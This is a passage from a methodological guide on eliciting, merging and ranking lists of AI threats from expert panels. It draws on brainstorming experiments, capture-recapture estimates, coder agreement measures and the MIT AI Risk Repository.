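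Another check compares the people invited with the people who replied. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), researchers invited 303 experts and 76 replied. AI safety specialists made up 35.6% of those invited and 38.2% of those who replied, which the researchers thought might mean that the most concerned experts were overrepresented. With 76 replies, however, the difference is about two people. The comparison also wouldn't show whether the more worried experts within each field were more likely to reply.

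If volunteers are more worried than their peers, people who put themselves forward should give higher estimates than people the facilitator sought out, and those who reply at once should give higher estimates than those who need three reminders. The facilitator can check this by recording how each person was recruited and how many reminders they needed, then comparing their estimates. An invitation that reveals little about the content can help prevent this bias. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used this approach, got answers from 15% of those contacted and found no sign of a large bias. Paying people for their time may also bring in some who don't care much about the subject. These measures can't fully rule out bias because, as *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) points out, nobody knows the whole population of AI experts.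 The sample could even be less worried than the field.

Specialists may overrate the threats they study, either because they chose their subject for its importance or because they spend so much time thinking about its worst cases. Saeri and colleagues name this as a possible bias in their study, where experts estimated severity only in their own areas. The bias would appear as a gap between specialists' and other panellists' ratings of the same threat. Checking for it requires everyone to rate at least a few threats outside their field, and the facilitator to know each person's specialism. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts about research priorities for AI reliability and security, but their anonymity prevented anyone from checking whether they had favoured their own areas. Giving each expert a code number linked to their field but not their name avoids this problem. A gap still doesn't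 show who is right, because the specialists may know more.

Staff of AI laboratories have jobs, and often shares, whose value depends on how the public and governments see their products. They might play down threats that invite regulation of their own models, or stress threats that come mainly from competitors. But without them the panel would lose its best knowledge of unreleased systems. Safety organisations can have the opposite incentive, since some raise money by drawing attention to particular threats. A difference between employers that persists among people with the same speciality is a sign that these interests are affecting answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) splits its 111 respondents into academia, industry and AI safety, which makes differences between employers visible.

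This check can fail when a group is too small. Of the 227 experts who told Saeri and colleagues what type of employer they had, only nine worked at a leading AI company, too few to compare with the others on most of the 24 threats. A facilitator can ask about employers, shareholdings and funding before the first round, limit the number of panellists from any one organisation, and recalculate the results without panellists who have a stake. If the order of the threats changes, the report should print both versions.

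## Collecting lists separately and estimating what they miss

Once the experts have agreed to take part, the facilitator has to choose whether to start with a discussion or have everyone write a list first. Psychologists' tests support writing lists first, although popular advice long favoured discussion. Alex Osborn, who promoted brainstorming, wrote in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone, provided the members aim for quantity, welcome wild ideas, build on one another's suggestions and hold back criticism. Psychologists who tested this claim found nearly the opposite.

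### Why experts should write before they talk

The usual test compares a group of people who talk together with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working alone. If several members of the nominal group have the same idea, it counts once. In the first such experiment, in 1958, nominal groups of four produced nearly twice as many different ideas in 12 minutes as real groups of four. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

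The evidence on quality is weaker. Nominal groups did better in all six experiments that used the summed quality scores of all the ideas, but that total rises almost automatically with the number of ideas. Results were mixed in experiments that used average quality or the number of good or original ideas.

Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to test three explanations. People in groups might leave the work to others (free riding), keep ideas to themselves for fear of what others will think, or be held back by having to wait their turn to speak (production blocking).

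To test free riding, they asked 48 schoolboys for ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some boys expected the researchers to assess them personally, and others expected their ideas to be pooled with three other people's and assessed together. Personal assessment raised the output of real groups from 24 ideas to 32 and that of nominal groups from 65 to 84, but most of the gap remained. Whether the boys worked alone or together accounted for 83% of the variation in output, and the type of assessment for 8%. The average originality and feasibility of the ideas hardly differed, so the nominal groups also had more good ideas.

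Fear of evaluation greatly reduced the number of ideas people produced when working alone. Students who believed that judges were rating them from behind a one-way mirror, or that psychology classes would watch a recording, produced about 26 ideas per topic instead of 47. The drop was about as large for harmless topics, such as television entertainment, as for politically awkward ones. But when Diehl and Stroebe introduced the same fear into both real groups and individual sessions, most of the gap in the number of ideas between groups and individuals remained.

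Their last experiment tested blocking directly. Groups of four brainstormed about unemployment, some of them in separate rooms with lights that showed who was speaking.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms with lights, free to speak at any time | 103 |
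| Alone, without lights | 106 |

Waiting for a turn cut output by more than half, even when nobody could hear anyone else. The groups had time to spare, since people in the face-to-face condition talked for only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, which keeps them from developing new ones. The figures are rough because each condition had only three groups, but the difference is too large to explain by chance.

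A later meta-analysis of earlier experiments confirmed that real groups produce fewer ideas, but the meta-analysts disputed the explanation. The loss was greater in larger groups, with an experimenter present, when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing, and when members of the nominal group had worked alone instead of in each other's company. The meta-analysts thought this pattern fitted social causes such as fear of evaluation well, blocking only marginally, and free riding badly. Defenders of the blocking explanation replied that blocking affects every real group and no nominal group, so the meta-analysis could show what made the loss larger or smaller but not how much of it came from blocking. The reply is convincing, because only an experiment that varies blocking can measure its effect.

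The dispute hardly matters for a first round on AI threats, because experts who write privately and anonymously neither wait for a turn nor face an audience. It matters more for a shared online document, where everyone can type at once but may still worry about who is reading. The participants in these experiments were students who had a quarter of an hour, so the size of the effect may be different for specialists who have a week. The experiments mostly measured the number of ideas, so it is unclear whether people who work alone are also better at choosing among them. Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop ideas individually and then meet to discuss and evaluate them.

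### What people leave off their own lists

Even people working alone and without pressure write down only part of what they know. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already written down.

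| Decision | Participants | Objectives ticked | Already on their own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, the average participant had left out of their own list slightly more than half of the objectives they later ticked. This was true even of the internship students, who had a week to think about their lists, with a reminder halfway, and were looking for internships at the time.

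The objectives that participants missed were important to them. In the second study, 35% of the participants did not list the objective that they ranked first a week later. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, against 7.4 for the ones they had listed. They gave only 2.9 to an objective that the researchers had added as a check, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw.

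A case at the technology company Seagate comes closer to an expert panel. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each on what the company's new software business should achieve. He prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and later let them correct their lists. The pooled list had 39 specific objectives, and the group agreed that it represented the business's aims. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. No objective came up in more than nine of the 12 interviews.

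If each expert has a 36% chance of naming a given threat, and the experts work independently, the chance that all nine members of a panel miss it is

$$(1 - 0.36)^9 \approx 0.018$$

or about 2%. For an obscure threat that each expert has only a 5% chance of naming, the chance that all nine miss it is 63%. Pooling is therefore a good remedy for ordinary forgetfulness, and a much weaker one for threats that hardly anyone thinks of.

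### Which prompts help

In a follow-up study, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) first asked students why they had missed so much when listing what they wanted from a poster for their room. About half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. The researchers then tested remedies for both problems.

Examples did not help students list their objectives in choosing a business school. Those who saw four sample objectives wrote no more of their own than those who saw none, after an adjustment for the four they had been given, and later recognised more objectives on the master list that they had missed (10.8 against 7.9). Examples seem to keep people thinking of similar objectives. Category names such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits" lengthened the lists from 9.2 entries to 12.7, but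 students who saw them later recognised just as many missed objectives as students who did not. The extra entries were apparently more specific versions of objectives that the others had covered in general terms.

A second attempt worked better, as long as people believed there was more to find. In the largest experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests. Five of these opened with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with a little thought.

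| Request | Objectives added, on average | Share of people who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missed (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

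The warning made most of the difference. Without it, four people in five read through their list and left it as it was. Participants given higher targets added more objectives, and rated the additions as highly as their first entries. Including category names with the warning led to slightly more additions, but the difference could have been chance. Categories may have been more useful to 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic, who listed an average of 7.25 objectives and added 4.5 more when they saw categories on a second page. But that experiment had no comparison group, so much of the increase may have come from having a second chance to add objectives.

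### From personal objectives to AI threats

These results should apply to threats as far as the problem is that experts forget ones they know about. An expert who has spent a month on election interference will think of threats to elections first, and may never get to accidents in hospitals, despite having read about them. A warning, a target and a set of categories could all help the expert remember more.

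Other parts of the comparison are weaker. People are the final authority on what they want, so when students ticked an objective, it was reasonable to count it as theirs. Nobody has that authority over threats, and an expert who recognises one on someone else's list may have known about it all along or may only find it plausible. An omission rate of one half therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that experts had left out half the threats they knew. Asking experts for many threats could also produce far-fetched ones. In the experiment, people who were asked for nine more objectives stopped at about five, which suggests that they didn't pad their lists freely, but inventing a danger is easier than inventing a personal wish.

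The experiments also measured omissions against a master list that other people had written, so they couldn't detect the omission of a threat that nobody had thought of. Some experts, such as laboratory staff bound by confidentiality agreements, know of threats that they can't write down, and no prompt will help them list those.

### Instructions for a first round

The evidence supports the following order of work. Each prompt draws the experts' attention in a particular direction, so the prompts with the most content should come last.

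1. Have the experts write alone, over several days, and promise that nobody except the facilitator will see who wrote what.
2. Show no examples. To explain the form of an entry (who does what with AI, and who is harmed), use a case from another field, such as a chemical spill.
3. When the lists come back, return each one to its writer with a warning that people who list things from memory often miss about half of them. Ask for a definite number of additions. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to double the list.
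4. Then offer broad categories, such as accidents, deliberate misuse, effects on work and institutions, and systems acting against their operators' wishes, along with a space for anything else.
5. Show a published list of threats only at the end, and ask the experts to add entries that they believe in, not just ones they recognise.
6. Record the step at which each entry arrived and, if possible, where the expert got it from.

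The facilitator should not limit the length of the lists. Under the Kyiv study's 10% rule, the experts stopped at about five threats each. The business students, who had no limit, started with about six objectives and found three to five more after a warning. A limit of five would have excluded those later objectives, which were no less important. Like the Kyiv rule, it would also exclude the unusual threats that justify asking several people. If the panel can score only eight or ten threats, the facilitator can shorten the list after merging, when everyone can see what is being dropped.

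### Estimating how many threats are still missing

The overlap between two separate lists suggests how much both of them miss. If they overlap heavily, the experts have probably covered most of what people like them could find, but if they barely overlap, a third expert would probably add many more threats. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many in a second catch carry a mark. Petersen devised this capture-recapture method in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrated into a Danish fjord.

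Suppose that there are $N$ threats to be found. One expert lists $a$ of them, another lists $b$, and $m$ appear on both lists. The second expert has then found $m$ of the first expert's $a$ threats. If the second expert was no more likely to find those threats than any others, the share $m/a$ should match the second expert's share of all threats, $b/N$. Therefore

$$\frac{m}{a} = \frac{b}{N} \quad\text{and so}\quad N = \frac{ab}{m}$$

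If two experts list 20 and 18 threats, and nine threats are on both lists, the estimated total is $20 \times 18 / 9 = 40$. Together the experts have found $20 + 18 - 9 = 29$ different threats, so about 11 are missing. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, reach the same formula using a two-by-two table.

| | On the second list | Not on the second list | Total |
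|---|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Not on the first list | 9 | 11 (estimated) | 20 (estimated) |
| Total | 18 | 22 (estimated) | 40 (estimated) |

If the experts work independently, the top row and the row below it should divide in the same proportion, so the missing cell is $11 \times 9 / 9 = 11$.

The formula is unstable when the overlap is small, and fails altogether when there is none. A version by the statistician Chapman corrects for small numbers:

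$$N = \frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{21 \times 19}{10} - 1 = 38.9$$

Its standard error in this example is about 6, so even if every assumption holds, the total could plausibly range from the 29 already found to about 50. The facilitator's judgement about which entries match adds to the uncertainty. The original formula would give 60 threats if a stricter reader accepted only six of the nine matches, and 30 if a more lenient reader found 12.

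A limit on list length also ruins the estimate. Suppose the same two experts may name only five threats each, and four threats appear on both lists. The formula then gives $5 \times 5 / 4$, or about six threats in all, because the limit has removed the entries on which the experts differed. For the same reason, the facilitator should calculate the estimate from the entries that experts wrote before they saw any categories or published list.

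### Why common reading makes the estimate too low

The formula assumes that all threats are equally easy to find, which is plainly untrue of AI. Experts who read the same reports and attend the same conferences will list the same well-known threats. The overlap then shows how well known those threats are and gives little information about how many others exist.

Suppose there are 60 threats. Twenty are famous, and each expert has an 80% chance of listing each one. The other 40 are obscure, with a 5% chance each. Each expert will list about 18 threats, 16 famous and two obscure. The two lists will share about 13 entries, nearly all of them famous, so the formula gives a total of 25. Since the experts have found 23 between them, the facilitator would conclude that about two threats are missing, when the true number is 37. A list from an AI model would be a poor second list for this purpose,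 because the model has probably learned from the same reports as the experts.

A varied panel can make the estimate too high. Suppose an expert on cyberattacks lists 20 threats and an expert on labour markets lists 18. If only three threats appear on both lists, the formula gives a total of 120. The estimate is therefore not a guaranteed minimum, although it will usually be too low for experts from one research community. Pairing people from the same field, or comparing two mixed panels, reduces the error from specialisation, but shared reading then pushes the estimate down again.

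Threats are also harder to count than fish, because the total depends on how finely the facilitator divides them. "Fraud with AI" could be one threat or a dozen. And the estimate leaves out any threat that no expert could have thought of.

### How the estimates fared against known totals

No one knows the true number of AI threats, but software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of defects. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had independently searched requirements documents for defects. Each of the eight documents had between 15 and 29 known defects and six to eight readers. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more readers and compared each team's estimate with the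 true number.

The median estimate from the formula above was 45% too low with two readers, and an extended version was still 34% too low with three. Briand and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. They also cite an earlier experiment on program code in which the estimates came out too high, apparently because the readers had already found nearly everything. But in most of the evidence the estimates are too low, which makes a list look more complete than it is.

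Correcting for this typical error failed when Briand and colleagues tried it. They adjusted the estimate for each document using the typical error from the others. In the example, if estimates from two lists are typically 45% too low, such a correction would raise the 40 threats to about 73. In their test, the worst underestimates stayed well below the true number, while other estimates overshot it. The correction also made the estimates more spread out, roughly tripling their variance for two readers.

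For four or more readers, they recommend a method called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form it needs only the number of lists $k$, the number of different threats $S$ on the pooled list, and the number $f_1$ that appear on just one list:

$$N = S + f_1 \times \frac{k-1}{k}$$

Entries that only one person found suggest that the list is missing others. At Seagate, three of the 39 objectives were each named by only one executive, so the formula gives $39 + 3 \times 11/12$, or about 42. That suggests a nearly complete list, though the same interviewer had prompted all 12 executives with similar categories, which probably increased the overlap. The Kyiv study can't be checked this way because the paper doesn't report how many threats only one expert named. A threat study should always publish that number, which is easy to record while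 merging the lists.

Even a poor estimate can help in deciding whether to continue. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated code inspections with two readers and judged the methods by how often they led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's version did best and beat the usual practice of never inspecting again. In a threat study, a high estimate of missing threats is a good reason to recruit more experts, but a low one is a weak reason to stop, because the estimate also comes out low when experts list the same threats from having read the same work.

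### Two hazard logs for the same equipment

Safety engineers have applied the method to something closer to a list of threats. Two contractors competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a military vehicle each had to keep a log of the ways the equipment could cause harm. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, compared the two logs halfway through the competition and at the end. The contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and spent almost the same time on the early safety work, 344 and 350 hours.

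| | First contractor | Second contractor | Shared | Found in all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| At the end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

The halfway row leaves out some optional features that the Ministry later abandoned. By the end, the two logs together appeared to have missed only one hazard. Caseley and colleagues thought the improvement might show the work maturing. But the estimated total also fell by about 20, and so many hazards are unlikely to have disappeared. Different auditors made the two comparisons, and the second had not seen the first one's results, so part of the change may come from the second auditor counting matches more generously. The logs may also have converged because both teams used similar techniques and checklists, which would make the final estimate too low.

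Some hazards were easy to match, but others were harder, as when one contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, and the other wrote only "human error". A few omissions were surprising, given that both teams employed experienced safety engineers. One team listed excessive vibration but missed inadequate ventilation, and the other did the reverse. The Ministry told the winning contractor about some of the hazards it had missed, which was probably the most useful result of the exercise. Comparing two threat lists in this way would be worthwhile even if nobody estimated the total number of threats.

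The contractors gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. They differed by one level on seven hazards, by two levels on three, and by three levels on two. In those last two cases, one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Differences between the two designs, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials, explained most of the discrepancies. In a study of AI threats, two experts could disagree as widely because they imagine different systems when they read the same words.

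### Three panels on the risks of software projects

Repeating the whole exercise with another panel is a broader check than comparing two people. Keil, Cule and colleagues (1998), in *A Framework for Identifying Software Project Risks*, asked more than 40 experienced project managers in Finland, Hong Kong and the United States what could make a software project fail. A separate panel in each country named risks and then ranked them in a Delphi study. The same team gave the full account in *Identifying software project risks* (Schmidt, Lyytinen and colleagues, 2001).

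All three panels independently chose the same 11 risks as among the most important. Lack of commitment from top management ranked first on average, followed by failure to win users' commitment and misunderstanding what the system was supposed to do. Only one of the 11, the introduction of new technology, was technical. Keil and colleagues treat each panel as a repetition of the same experiment and suggest that the shared risks are in some sense universal.

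The agreement is good evidence that those 11 risks were not peculiar to one panel or country, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete. The 11 had been selected for importance, so using them in the capture-recapture formula would have the same effect as limiting the length of the lists. The panelists were also all managers, and their ratings reflected this. They tended to give high ratings to risks outside their control, such as the behaviour of executives and users, and lower ratings to risks they felt able to handle, such as poor planning and staffing. A panel of users might well have ranked the managers' mistakes highest.

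The managers on all three panels, each in a different country, also concentrated on risks inside their organisations and gave little attention to outside events. Keil and colleagues themselves added that natural disasters and changes in the market could also make a project fail. To find similar gaps in a list of AI threats, a second panel should differ from the first in profession as well as nationality. If the first panel consists of AI researchers, the second could include nurses, bank investigators or power grid operators.

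## Merging the lists into one

At the end of the first round, the facilitator may have 40 or 50 entries to merge into a single list. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that a Delphi's outcome can depend on how expert and impartial its organisers are, and merging gives them unusual discretion. They decide which threats count as separate, how broad each one is and what to call it. Readers can seldom check these decisions. Neither Gordon and Helmer nor the Kyiv researchers published enough detail for anyone to repeat their merging.

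### From raw entries to a draft list

Before the merging starts, someone who will take no part in it replaces the name on each entry with a code, keeps the key, and shuffles the entries so that each expert's are no longer grouped together. Otherwise the facilitator may treat a famous professor's odd entry as an insight and a junior engineer's as a mistake.

Next, the facilitator should split entries that combine separate threats. "Governments will use AI for propaganda and surveillance" contains two, since a government could do either without the other. If the facilitator leaves it whole, everyone else's entries on propaganda and on surveillance will end up in one group. But an entry should stay whole if its point is the link between two events, as when an expert writes that competition will make companies skip safety tests and release a dangerous model.

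The facilitator then groups entries that describe the same threat. Shared vocabulary is a poor guide to which entries belong together. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) give the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data or a government spying on people. It helps to ask who does what to whom in each entry and ignore the keywords.

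When similar threats are grouped into one entry, one of the experts' own sentences is usually better than a new one. The panel in Kyiv chose the wording by vote. A facilitator who tries to please every expert with a threat in the group tends to write something like "misuse of synthetic media", which covers cloned voices, faked videos of politicians and forged evidence. Nobody could estimate the likelihood of something that broad. If no concrete sentence covers a group, the group is probably too big.

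Each expert then receives the merged draft, their own original entries and a note of where each entry went. They say whether the draft keeps the meaning of their entries, since only the person who wrote an entry can tell. If an expert objects, the facilitator should normally undo the merge, because a wrong merge removes a threat before anyone has judged it, while an unnecessary split only gives the panel one more line to read.

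Throughout, the facilitator keeps a record that links every merged threat to its sources. The entries below are invented.

| Entry | What the expert wrote | Decision | Merged threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2c | Scammers clone a grandchild's voice and beg for money | Grouped with 7a | 4. Criminals use cloned voices to make people send money |
| 7a | A fake call from the boss gets an accountant to pay | Grouped with 2c after discussion | 4, as above |
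| 5b | Governments will use AI for propaganda and surveillance | Split | 9. Governments use AI to spread propaganda; 12. Governments use AI to watch their critics |
| 8d | Deepfakes | Unclear; the expert explained that it meant forged evidence | 15. People use AI to forge evidence for trials |
| 6a | AI is overhyped | Not a threat; the expert withdrew it | None |

The record also shows how many experts named each threat, and the estimates of missing threats depend on these counts. The rules for splitting and grouping should be set before anyone reads the entries. Similarly, Khodyakov and colleagues advise researchers to plan any changes to the items between rounds before collecting data, to avoid bias.

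### Two coders and a measure of their agreement

A single person's grouping may reflect that person's habits, so two people (called coders) usually group the entries independently, then compare results and discuss the differences. The published figure should be their level of agreement before the discussion, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything.

One way to measure it is to look at every possible pair of entries and ask whether each coder put the two together. Forty entries form 780 pairs. Suppose that the coders' decisions come out like this:

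| | Second coder: same threat | Second coder: different threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: same threat | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| First coder: different threats | 20 | 710 | 730 |
| Total | 50 | 730 | 780 |

They agree on 740 of the 780 pairs, or 95%. That sounds excellent, but nearly all of it comes from pairs that nobody would have merged, such as job losses and nerve gas. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if each coder had merged the same number of pairs at random:

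$$p_e = \left(\frac{50}{780}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{730}{780}\right)^2 \approx 0.88$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.949 - 0.880}{1 - 0.880} \approx 0.57$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these coders agreed only moderately. By a cruder measure, both coders merged only 30 of the 70 pairs that at least one of them merged.

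Low agreement usually means that the rules or the entries are vague. High agreement shows that the two coders applied the rules in the same way, but the grouping may still be wrong. For example, two coders who know no biology may both merge a threat about designing a new virus with one about brewing a known toxin. It is therefore better to use coders from different fields, and the experts still need to check the grouping themselves.

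### How merging can decide the ranking

Suppose nine experts each name one top concern. Three name deepfakes and two name written disinformation, which are both forms of false information. Two name autonomous drones and two name engineered viruses, which are both weapons. The facilitator can produce three different winners, depending on which answers are merged.

| How the facilitator merges | Votes | Leading threat |
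|---|---|---|
| Two broad threats | False information 5, weapons 4 | False information |
| False information split | Weapons 4, deepfakes 3, disinformation 2 | Weapons |
| Both split | Deepfakes 3, disinformation 2, drones 2, viruses 2 | Deepfakes |

The experts' opinions are the same in every row. A facilitator could move weapons to the top, deliberately or by accident, without changing any votes.

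Splitting a threat instead raises its combined share when the panel scores every threat and the facilitator converts the scores into shares. In Kyiv, disinformation through "fake news and fake sources" received 45 of 308 points, or 14.6%. If fake news and fake sources had been listed as separate threats and each had received 45 points, disinformation would have had 90 of 353 points, or 25.5%.

Letting experts choose several threats instead of one removes most of the vote-splitting, since someone who worries about false information can choose both deepfakes and disinformation. Ranking the threats under both a coarser and a finer grouping is also worthwhile. This takes only the record of sources if experts gave top choices, but if they gave scores, the panel has to be asked about the parts as well as the whole. If a threat leads under both groupings, its position depends little on the merging.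 If it leads under only one, the report should say so.

### How broad a threat should be

Two entries probably belong together if they have the same cause, the same victims and the same remedy.

| Entries | Cause | Victims | Remedy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice of a grandchild; cloned voice of a boss | The same kind of fraud | Families; companies | Call back on a known number | Merge |
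| A chatbot invents a drug dose; a campaign spreads false medical advice | Error; intent | Patients | Better testing; finding and closing the campaign's accounts | Keep apart |
| A terrorist designs a virus with AI; a state laboratory does | Different actors | Anyone | Screening of DNA orders; treaties and inspections | Keep apart |

Applied literally, the tests would rule out nearly every merge, because no two frauds have quite the same victims. When the tests conflict, the remedy should usually count most, at least if the list is for people deciding what to do. A bank and a charity for the elderly might want to keep the two kinds of voice fraud separate, while a national government probably would not.

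Another way to check a threat's breadth is to ask an expert how likely it is. If the expert has to ask which kind, the threat is too broad. Threats that differ only in their setting, such as fraud by phone and fraud by video call, are too narrow. A list also shouldn't contain both a threat and a part of it. If "cyberattacks" and "cyberattacks on power grids" were separate threats, the panel would judge attacks on power grids twice.

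### 1,725 risks in 24 categories

The largest effort to merge lists of AI threats, the MIT AI Risk Repository, worked from documents instead of panellists. It was the source of the ready-made list that Saeri and colleagues gave to their 272 experts. Its compilers searched databases, followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, and found 74 documents that classify the risks of AI. Five of the compilers copied out the risks, keeping as close as possible to the original words, which gave 1,725 entries.

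Slattery and colleagues started with a 2022 classification of risks from language models, by researchers at DeepMind, and tried to fit the entries into its six areas. When entries did not fit, they changed the categories and tried again. Most of the misfits concerned failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on their security, and competition between developers or weak governance. They ended up with seven domains and 24 subdomains. They acknowledge that starting from an existing framework, though quicker, influenced how they saw everything else.

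Three of the compilers divided the sorting, with one person assigning each risk to a subdomain and consulting the team where that seemed useful. They placed 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87%). The others had too little detail or did not meet the compilers' definition of a risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people sort the risks independently would have reduced error, and they have not tested whether outsiders would sort them the same way. They report that two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 articles in a trial, but the screeners were deciding which documents to include, so it is still unknown how often two people would put the same risk in the same subdomain.

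The domains still overlap considerably. Slattery and colleagues write that many risks span several domains, and the reviewer assigned each of these to the most relevant one. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or misuse. An earlier edition, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), updated in 2025 to cover 65 documents, has 4% of the risks under misinformation and 6% in a subdomain of misuse that covers disinformation, surveillance and influence. Someone who looked only under misinformation would miss most of the deliberate disinformation.

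The division is defensible because the two groups of risks mostly have different causes. The documents attributed 90% of the risks under "false or misleading information" to AI systems, and 70% of those in the misuse subdomain to people. But the misuse subdomain also groups propaganda with surveillance, even though their remedies have little in common.

Some documents classified risks by cause and others by the harm done, and no single scheme could hold both. The compilers handled this very well by giving each risk two sets of labels. One set covers the risk's domain, and the other covers whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system is in use. A facilitator can do the same. Labels let readers regroup the threats themselves, which they can't do once the facilitator has merged them.

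The figure of 1,725 is a count of entries, like the 46 in Kyiv. Slattery and colleagues at one point call them "distinct risks", but they describe no step for removing duplicates, and the total includes general headings as well as the risks listed under them. The number of categories has barely changed as the database has grown. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2024 update* (2024) has 23 subdomains, and the database then held roughly 1,070 risks, according to the version history in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). A year later it held more than 1,700, and the only new subdomain was for risks from several AI systems interacting. The list may be nearly complete at that level of detail, or the categories may be so broad that almost anything fits into one of them.

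### Pooling documents and pooling people

The number of documents that mention a threat is a poor measure of how many people independently thought of it. Each expert on a panel hands in one list, but a team that publishes three documents is counted three times in a collection. The 65 documents in the earlier edition include three related classifications from DeepMind, and the ones from 2021 and 2022 cover the same 13 subdomains. At least 27 of the 65 are reviews of earlier work, so they partly repeat one another's lists.

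Compilers who work from documents also may not learn that they have misread one unless they ask its author. Slattery and colleagues report asking authors for documents that the search had missed, but don't report asking whether the risks had been put in the right place. The search excluded documents in languages other than English, and those about a single sector or a single category of risk. A specialist who has written about only one danger could sit on a panel, but their paper would not normally qualify for the repository.

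On the other hand, documents stay the same, so anyone can download the database, go back to the original wording and sort the risks again. That is impossible with a panel if the facilitator has thrown away the raw lists. The two approaches also work well in sequence. For example, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the repository's categories, since the documents could not provide those ratings.

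### What a majority vote removes

A merged list may still be too long to rank. In a ranking-type Delphi, the facilitator commonly asks each expert to tick the most important threats and keeps those that more than half the panel ticked. This removes confused entries, but it also removes threats that only a specialist can see.

Suppose that one member of a panel of nine knows of a serious threat, and each of the other eight has a 20% chance of knowing enough to vote for it. If the threat needs five votes to stay on the list, the chance that it gets the other four is about 6%. If two votes were enough, it would stay on the list 83% of the time.

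On the larger scale of the repository, a majority rule would delete 19 of the 24 subdomains. Only five appear in more than half of the 65 documents: unfair discrimination, loss of privacy, disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and unreliable systems. AI systems pursuing their own goals would narrowly miss, at 48%. Dangerous capabilities (25%) and competition between developers (21%) would also go, although the 272 experts put both in a three-way tie for the highest severity. A threat's absence from a document isn't quite equivalent to a vote against it, since many of the documents are about a single type of AI, but an expert who leaves a box unticked may not mean it as a vote against the threat either.

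Voting may not be worth the losses, because people seem to be poor at picking out the best entries. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, tested this by having interactive and nominal groups both produce ideas and select from them. Half of the groups kept the two tasks strictly separate and the other half combined them. The nominal groups produced more ideas, as usual, and their ideas were more original but less feasible. The ideas they selected were no better than those the interactive groups selected, and selection was not significantly better than chance.

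Having experts write alone gets more threats onto the list, but poor selection can erase that advantage. The best idea on a longer list is likely to be better, but an idea drawn at random from 80 is on average no better than one drawn at random from 30 of the same average quality.

Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, add that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones. The closest equivalent of feasibility for threats is plausibility, and voters are partly right to prefer plausible threats, because likelihood matters. This preference becomes a problem when they mistake familiarity for plausibility. The experiments were about ideas in general, and experts may choose better among threats in their own field, but most of the experts voting on a specialist's threat work in other fields.

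### Protecting minority threats

The simplest remedy is not to vote. Saeri and colleagues kept all 24 threats by having experts rate severity only in their own areas. If the list has to shrink, the ballot should include an "I can't judge this" option, and the facilitator should count only the votes of those who can judge. A threat with two votes for, one against and six abstentions would then stay on the list, whereas a rule requiring a majority of all voters would remove it. The ballot should also have separate options for "too minor" and "badly worded", because a badly worded threat should be rewritten rather than dropped.

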